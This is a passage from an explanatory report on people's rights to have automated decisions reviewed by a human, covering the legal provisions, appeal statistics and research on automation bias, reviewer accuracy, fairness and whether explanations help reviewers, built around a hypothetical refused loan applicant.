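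Crenshaw criticized an October version of this presumption, which also depended on whether the output was consistent with the final decision. He argues that the rule confuses correlation with causation, because it would cover a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That can happen, but a rejected applicant has no way to find out how the recruiter reached the decision, while an employer can keep a record of it.

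Deployers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large exception. A company could try to use it to refuse a review to anyone whose loan or deposit was small. The August draft would have made the deployer prove that a review was unreasonable, based on factors such as the harm, whether it was reversible and the cost of a review. It would also have presumed a review to be reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, such as housing.

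Another part of the draft was less protective. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. If Brandt asked for a review without mentioning the court judgment, a reviewer following this example would find a working model and a score of 0.87, and confirm the refusal. The draft required a fuller review when a person's request indicated that the system lacked important information, so the quality of Brandt's review depended partly on what she already knew.

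The draft also set deadlines that are not in the statute: 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. The Colorado Department of Law revised the draft in October before adopting the final rules, so these details may have changed. Business groups wanted less prescriptive standards, while consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, urged the department to strengthen the rules.

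Many organisations don't have to offer the review. The statute exempts insurers already covered by Colorado's separate rules on algorithms in insurance, and most health-care organisations except when they act as employers. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. Depending on how courts read that exclusion, someone accused of fraud by a system like MiDAS could have no right to the review.

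Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it creates no new right for individuals to sue. If a violation can be fixed, the deployer usually has 60 days to fix it before facing legal action, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, legislators gave the Department of Law US$46,190 for the new work, based on an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Existing staff can help, but the department is unlikely to pursue many individual refusals.

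California's privacy regulations, which also apply from 1 January 2027, require businesses either to let people opt out of automated significant decisions or to offer an appeal to a person who can overturn them, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. The rules cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making, so employers there have more reason to add a human reviewer. There is an exception for some hiring and admissions tools that assess ability without unlawful discrimination.

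| Law | Decisions a person can challenge | Time limit for the organisation | Where to go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Solely automated, under the contract or consent exception | One month, extendable by two | Data protection authority or court |
| UK Article 22C | Solely automated, with significant effects | One month, extendable by two | ICO or court |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse and materially influenced by software | None in the statute; 45 days in the August draft rules | Complaint to the attorney general |
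| Digital Services Act | Platforms' restrictions on content, accounts and payments | No fixed number of days | Certified dispute body or court |
| Platform Work Directive | Taken or supported by software, about platform workers | Two weeks | National courts and authorities |

### Reaching a person instead of a chatbot

A right to human review is of little use if Brandt's letter goes to a chatbot that keeps sending her back to the application form. EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, which have applied since 19 June 2026, partly address this. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain its products, customers can ask to speak to a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person must speak to them in the language the company used for its pre-contractual information.

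This is a right to an explanation of the product, and the employee who provides it needn't have any power over a refusal. A customer who waits to speak to someone might reach an employee who can only read out the chatbot's result, such as "0.87, refuse". The Platform Work Directive's contact person is more useful, because platforms must give that person the competence and authority to discuss and explain a decision about a worker.

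### Few people appeal, and many of them win

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to older Americans. They often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, an American health policy organisation, the plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million of these requests in 2023, or 6.4 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials. The figures don't show how many denials involved software.

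People who appeal are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that about four in five of all denials were wrong. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal if the patient clearly qualifies for the treatment, so unchallenged denials may be wrong less often. They could also be wrong more often, if the patients were too ill to appeal or didn't know they could.

If a is the share of denials that people appeal, s the share of appeals that succeed and u the unknown share of unchallenged denials that were wrong, the overall error rate is

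e = a × s + (1 − a) × u

This calculation counts every denial overturned on appeal as an error and every denial upheld as correct. With the 2023 figures, e = 0.096 + 0.883u, where e is the share of all denials that were wrong and u is the share of unchallenged denials that were wrong. The error rate was 9.6 per cent if none of the unchallenged denials were wrong, and about 98 per cent if all of them were. The appeal figures don't determine where in that range the true rate lies.

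A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it later, in which case the health plan was right to refuse on the evidence it had. A plan may also give in because defending a denial costs more than the treatment.

Estimating u requires examining denials that were not appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did something similar in a 2022 report, taking a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage organisations had issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the denied requests for approval met Medicare's coverage rules. The years differ, so this doesn't give the error rate for 2023, but it shows that the error rate in a random sample can be far below the success rate on appeal, which was above 80 per cent. An error rate of 13 per cent would still be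 a serious failure, amounting to about 416,000 of the 3.2 million denials in 2023.

By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Few disputes go on to the certified dispute bodies outside the platforms. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52 per cent of the decisions in the cases they closed. This rate may be higher because users who persist this far have stronger cases, rather than because outside bodies are more generous than the platforms' own reviewers. Most of these decisions also concern a single post, so they are a rough guide at best to how a suspended worker or a rejected borrower would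 fare.

### Who can use an appeal

An individual right of appeal places the greatest burden on the people least able to manage it. Brandt has to understand the letter, obtain documents, write a clear argument and wait, perhaps while also looking for another lender. Someone who is ill, works two jobs or reads the language poorly may give up, even with a stronger case than Brandt's. In Michigan, many people accused of fraud missed the deadline because the agency had not notified them properly. If only confident applicants get the bank's mistakes corrected, the remaining errors will increasingly affect everyone else.

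Automatic review removes some of the burden of appealing. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. The patient doesn't have to file a second appeal, but this doesn't help the large majority of patients who never file a first one. An agency could go further and have a person examine every decision to stop a benefit before it takes effect. That would be expensive, and it would help only if the reviewers had time to read the files.

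CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warns that review rights over routine matters such as shift assignments would take staff away from people with serious cases. The concern is reasonable, because time spent reviewing shift changes leaves less for dismissals. But the Colorado statute already excludes low-stakes decisions such as routine scheduling, and the argument is weaker against reviewing refused loans or lost benefits. The argument also supports assigning reviews according to the harm at stake, which would help people who don't know how to complain.

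An affected person can also have someone else argue her case. Article 80 of the GDPR lets her authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for her, and EU countries may let such organisations act without individual authorisation. The Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive also provide for representatives. The French drivers complained about Uber this way, through a human rights association. An experienced adviser will know what to ask for and may notice that several clients have the same problem. This works only if such organisations have enough money and people can find them.

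Organisations can also use one successful complaint to find other mistakes. Suppose the bank's name search has attached strangers' debts to 200 applicants, and 20 of them complain and win. If the bank treats each complaint separately, the other 180 stay rejected. It could instead compare the date of birth on every court record with the applicant's and reconsider all 200 decisions. The ICO recommends monitoring the results of reviews because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

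A bank that benefits from ignoring the pattern may not act without pressure from a regulator or a collective lawsuit. The Robodebt class action led the government to cancel debts in bulk, whereas individual tribunal victories had left the method in use. But collective cases can take years, and they suit faults that affect many people. A ruling against the name search would help all 200 applicants, but Brandt would still need a reviewer to read her new employment contract.

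## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer reading Ilse Brandt's file may notice that the debt belongs to a stranger and approve the loan, or may miss this and confirm the refusal. The same reviewer may also overturn a correct decision in another file. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if reviewers correct more than they introduce.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Officers review every decision and correct 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 200 errors, but they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285. The bank ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than it would have had without the review.

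Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f, or d / f > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 19, so to reduce errors overall, officers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The officers in the example are only about 13 times as likely. To break even, they would have to correct 57 per cent of the errors instead of 40, or wrongly overturn 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions instead of 3. A change in f matters more than an equal change in d, because one percentage point of f is 95 decisions and one percentage point of d is 5.

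The condition gets harder to meet as the machine becomes more accurate. Reviewers need a ratio of only 2.3 if the machine is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but 99 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

The reasoning so far treats every error as equally bad. If each error the officers correct would have done twice as much harm as each one they introduce, the review in the example is worthwhile, because 2 × 200 is more than 285. A bank can also limit the harm by choosing which decisions officers review. If they see only refusals, they can't turn away anyone the software accepted, though they may lend to people who won't repay.

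Studies of human review measure four different outcomes, and often merge them.

| Outcome | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the reviewer keeps the machine's output | 9,515 of 10,000 |
| Errors caught | How many wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 200 of 500 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | How many right outputs the reviewer overturns | 285 of 9,500 |
| Fairness | Whether the results differ between groups of people | Unknown |

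Officers who never opened a file would have an agreement rate of 100 per cent and leave 500 errors, fewer than the officers who reviewed the files. Assessing fairness requires separate catch rates for each group. Suppose 250 of the 500 errors affected citizens and 250 affected foreigners. Officers who corrected 160 of the errors affecting citizens and 40 of those affecting foreigners would have an overall catch rate of 40 per cent, but the rate would be 64 per cent for citizens and 16 per cent for foreigners.

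### How many errors do reviewers catch?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
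|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates held across the later 40 images, the very experienced group would have rated about 71 per cent correctly, barely more than the 70 per cent of suggestions that were correct. The inexperienced group would have rated about 62 per cent correctly, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion.

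*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Also, a clinic would probably stop using a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

In another mammography study, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so at least some of them seem to have searched less carefully rather than seen the cancer and dismissed it.

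False alarms can mislead reviewers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that expertise protects people, especially as even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography study were susceptible.

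Doctors also miss errors in text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions.

How many errors people catch depends on what they need to know to recognise one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

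The participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand which figures the rules counted. Similarly, a bank officer might notice a misspelt name on a court record but not that the debt is too old to count under the bank's policy.

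The same lack of knowledge made people reject correct output. One suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowing two methods of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants handled it correctly.

Overall, participants were right about two-thirds of the time. This was a large improvement on the machine's seven suggestions, only three of which were right, but tossing a coin would also have been expected to do better than the machine. The experiment is better evidence of which errors people miss than of whether reviewing a good system is worthwhile.

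### Knowing when to trust a score

A reviewer can catch a wrong digit by checking the source, but can't look up whether a defendant will miss a court date. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested how people use scores for predictions of this kind. They recruited online workers in the United States. Of these, 1,156 predicted whether defendants would be rearrested or fail to appear before trial, and another 732 predicted whether borrowers would default.

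Each participant estimated the risk for 40 people from real past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some participants saw only a profile, and others also saw an algorithm's estimate, presented in one of five ways. The researchers scored each prediction as

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 30 per cent therefore scores 0.51 if the defendant is rearrested or misses court, and 0.91 otherwise.

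Almost every way of presenting the algorithm's estimate made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm. Their average score on defendants was 0.768, compared with the algorithm's 0.803. Since 32.3 per cent of the sampled defendants were rearrested or missed court, answering "30 per cent" every time would have scored about 0.78 on average (0.323 × 0.51 + 0.677 × 0.91), slightly better than participants did by trying to distinguish between defendants.

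Green and Chen also found that participants couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. So a score can improve people's average accuracy even if they can't tell which scores are wrong. The participants were not judges or loan officers, and Green and Chen warn against assuming that professionals behave the same way.

Professionals can also give a machine's output too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists underweighted them and treated them as independent of their own judgement. Telling reviewers to trust the software more might stop them from overriding correct outputs, but they would probably let more errors through, so it would be a poor general remedy.

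### Is the combination better than the machine alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results measured in different units, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A positive value means the combination did better.

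| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| – where people alone outperformed AI | +0.46 |
| – where AI alone outperformed people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for two tasks. When people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, they were 55 per cent accurate alone, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. When people identified birds, they were 81 per cent accurate alone, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 90 per cent, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a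 task may also be better at deciding when to follow the AI.

The relevant comparison depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to give its recruiters software wants to know whether they would do better with it than without it, and on average they would. A regulator relying on recruiters to correct the software wants to know whether recruiters and software together do better than the software alone. In these experiments, adding a person typically makes performance worse if the software is already more accurate than the person.

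A human reviewer may be worth having even if average accuracy falls slightly, because the reviewer might catch a rare catastrophic error or consider new evidence from the affected person. The experiments measure performance on a set task, so they don't settle whether to have a reviewer.

Newer systems based on generative AI show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and their October 2026 results cover 420 papers with 1,955 measured effects. People working with AI again outperformed people alone (+0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the effects allowed the second comparison, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

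The agents may have missed studies or misread figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no papers, which makes the pattern found in both more credible. Results vary so much between experiments that a bank could not use either average to predict how its own officers would perform.

AI can also help people do the checking. When a person who is sued for a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment without hearing their side, so the accuracy of the creditor's paperwork matters a great deal. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps reviewers check whether the documents meet the legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. With its help, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 per cent. They made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance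 owed and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address, and mostly worked faster.

These results come from comparing people with and without AI assistance, so they fit the general finding that AI helps people perform better. They are still encouraging for someone like Brandt, because a wrong address on a court record may be the only sign that the debtor is someone else.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

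Experimenters know the right answer, so they can count the errors that reviewers catch and the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. A bank usually can't count these for the applicants it refused. But laboratory tasks differ from office work in ways that could make reviewers seem better or worse than they are.

Human reviewers may look worse in experiments because they often get little information beyond what the machine had. Green and Chen's participants read the same loan details that the algorithm used and, unlike a credit officer, couldn't phone the borrower. The stakes also differ, since those participants earned at most US$4 for the task, whereas a professional's mistake can lead to somebody losing their home.

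Reviewers may look better in experiments because experimenters ask for a judgement on every case and set no daily target. The British hiring managers the ICO described often barely looked at candidates their software ranked low. Errors are also far more common in experiments. The radiologists received a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, but an officer whose software is wrong 1 per cent of the time would see about one error in every 100 files. These experiments don't show how well people catch such rare errors.

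Laboratory studies can therefore show that skilled people miss errors and which kinds they tend to miss, but not the values of d and f for a particular office. A bank can estimate d by planting errors, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests. To estimate f, it needs independent experts to re-examine a sample of the decisions its officers overturned.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Experiments largely support this, but evidence from workplaces is more mixed.

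### Reviewers at work

A software fault in Pennsylvania created a rare test of reviewers on the job. In August 2016, Allegheny County began giving its child welfare call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for the children in each report of possible abuse or neglect. The workers decided which reports to investigate. The county later found that the system had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores.

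De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that call workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The call workers had apparently recognised serious cases despite the low scores.

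They were less successful when the score was too high. The system marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They still investigated 57 per cent of the reports marked by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all marked reports.

This is stronger evidence about real work than an experiment with volunteers, because experienced staff were deciding about actual children. But it is a limited measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the study defined the right score as the one the model should have produced, which may itself have been wrong about a family. The workers could also open the county's records, which reviewers elsewhere often can't do.

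*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice. In randomly selected cases, a judge received the scores and a recommendation before deciding on a defendant's initial release. Random selection matters because judges might otherwise consult the scores mainly in difficult cases.

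*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial score and found that the score's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. This differs from the usual result in the meta-analysis, where people working with AI did better than either alone when people alone were better than the AI. The trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how others would respond.

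Judges can differ greatly in how well they review an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though having one did little to predict misconduct before trial. The stronger judges seemed better at choosing which additional information to use. How often a judge overrides the software therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the overrides correct errors or add new ones.

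### Does review make decisions fairer?

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They gave each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and asked them to choose one applicant from each pair.

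The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well. One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had.

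The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the AI graded that person much higher. The advice still affected their choices by gender. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with AI as without it.

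A low agreement rate therefore does not guarantee that reviewers are independent of the software. If they choose the recommended applicant 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, a consistent bias in the advice can still affect who is hired over hundreds of decisions.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Its experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that participants failed to detect the bias, because the researchers had told them about it. The discriminatory model also predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' tests (about 91 to 92 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair model), so professionals who followed it may have been putting profit before fairness. In later interviews, participants saw their role as representing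 their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

Overrides can introduce unfairness even when the software's recommendations don't change. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention widened after judges received risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the scores did not significantly change existing disparities.

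The most favourable evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

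| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who checked the list contacted a more balanced group from it, with a ratio of 0.79. The candidates they then found by searching were even more balanced, at 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are fairer than either alone.

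The comparison between recruiters and the AI is more convincing than the claim about the two combined. Recruiters chose which lists to check, partly by the job's difficulty and industry, so the vacancies with checked lists may have differed from the rest. The AI's own recommendations were already slightly more balanced for those vacancies. The overall ratios also compare women and men across all available CVs, not only among people qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 may partly reflect which jobs employers advertised.

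Jobindex's portal also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas participants in the European Commission's experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality beside the AI's grades. Jobindex doesn't know whether the people it contacts get the jobs, so the study can't show whether more balanced lists led employers to hire more women.

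## Why do reviewers defer, and what helps them judge better?

A credit officer can read Ilse Brandt's file and confirm the refusal without noticing that the debt belongs to somebody else. The officer may have seen the score of 0.87 first and leaned towards refusal before reading the file, or may have rushed because 40 more files were waiting. Hiding the score would prevent only the first problem, so a bank needs to know why its officers defer before it chooses a remedy.

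### Why reviewers follow the machine

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to estimate the prices of New York flats, most of them with the help of a model. The model added US$350,000 for each bathroom however many bedrooms the flat had, so it overpriced a one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms. People who saw its prediction corrected part of the error, but their estimates were still less accurate than those of people who had no model. On ordinary flats, having the model made people more accurate.

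Attention also fades when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but an officer whose software is wrong once in 100 files has a similar reason to stop looking. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described in 1983 the irony that an organisation automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

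Some British hiring managers rejected low-scoring candidates after only a glance, mainly because of their caseload. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Reviewers also defer more when disagreeing takes extra work, even on a single case. Beck, Eckman and colleagues had online workers check emissions figures and required some of them to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. Those workers accepted more wrong figures than the others. If an officer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to fill in a form to override it, the form will probably deter some justified overrides.

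An officer may also have no evidence for questioning the score. If the screen shows only the data the model used, including the stranger's debt, even a careful officer will reach the same refusal. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's early advice that reviewers should have information beyond the system's inputs and consider things the software can't measure, such as skills that don't show up in an application form.

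Even an officer who spots the mistake may let it stand, because only disagreement carries a risk of blame. If the officer approves Brandt's loan against the software's advice and she defaults, the file will show who overruled the software. If the officer wrongly confirms the refusal, the bank will probably never find out. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because its recommendation could later prove correct. It also reports that Robodebt employees formally responsible for checking debt notices processed many without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

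Reviewers' skills can also decline. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it for others. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, bank officers who only check a model's answers may become worse at checking them, so a bank should have them decide some applications without the model.

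### Why overrides can follow prejudice

Officers override some kinds of results more than others, because they need a reason to doubt a result and surprise gives them one. Suppose an officer believes that foreigners are bad at repaying loans. When the software approves a foreign applicant, the officer is surprised and searches the file for a problem. When it refuses one, the officer sees nothing unusual and moves on. The officer may have a genuine reason for every override and still treat foreigners worse, because the officer checks their approvals more closely than their refusals.

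Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this habit in the Netherlands. In one experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, so people seem to bring the habit to the software. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this effect. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it, and such awareness may not last.

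If a manager tries to reduce deference by telling officers to override more often, the officers' prejudices could also affect more decisions, unless the manager compares the overrides for different groups of applicants.

### Do explanations help?

If officers defer because they don't understand the score, explaining it should help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone who had a model saw the same flats and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its formula.

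People who saw the formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no more likely to follow it when it was right. They were also worse at noticing a serious mistake. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, their estimates stayed closer to its price than those of people who couldn't see the formula. In the fourth experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the flat's unusual layout, so the formula had probably drawn attention away from the flat. This complicates the argument that banks should use models simple enough to read, because a readable model can help an officer find a mistake but can also distract the officer from the file.

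Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies that had reported that explanations made people more accurate. The AI in those studies was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. Explanations could therefore have seemed to help just by making people defer more. The researchers instead chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test.

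On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's top answer also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, these explanations helped people correct the AI, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious. In a sample of comments from participants who saw explanations, 9 per cent said they used them to skim the text, so they read less of what might have exposed an error.

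The same thing can happen to professionals. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from models that the researchers had made systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

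| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and that gain could have been due to chance. The EDPS describes another experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations that came with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

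*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) proposes that deference is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. This offers a way to predict when explanations will help. Five studies, in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, supported this account. When the task was hard to do unaided, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but they helped less when they were difficult to understand. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced deference.

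Suppose a bank officer reviewing automated decisions is willing to spend up to 60 minutes for each error found. If a check takes 10 minutes, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10/60, or about 17 per cent, so the officer won't check software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If an explanation cuts the check to 2 minutes, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent and the officer will check. Rare errors, heavy caseloads and weak rewards all make the officer less likely to check.

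On this view, an explanation is useful to a reviewer if it makes an error easier to find. "Court judgment: −0.06" shows the officer what lowered Brandt's score, but the officer would still have to search for the court record to check it. A link that opens the record next to her application, with both dates of birth highlighted, might let the officer check it in a few seconds. Many of the explanations in the unfavourable experiments gave people a reason to believe the answer but no easy way to test it.

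Banks shouldn't choose explanations by asking officers which ones they like. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 70 per cent of participants found the AI useful when experts had written its explanations and the display adapted to its confidence, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence. However, the first group was not significantly more accurate than the second.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

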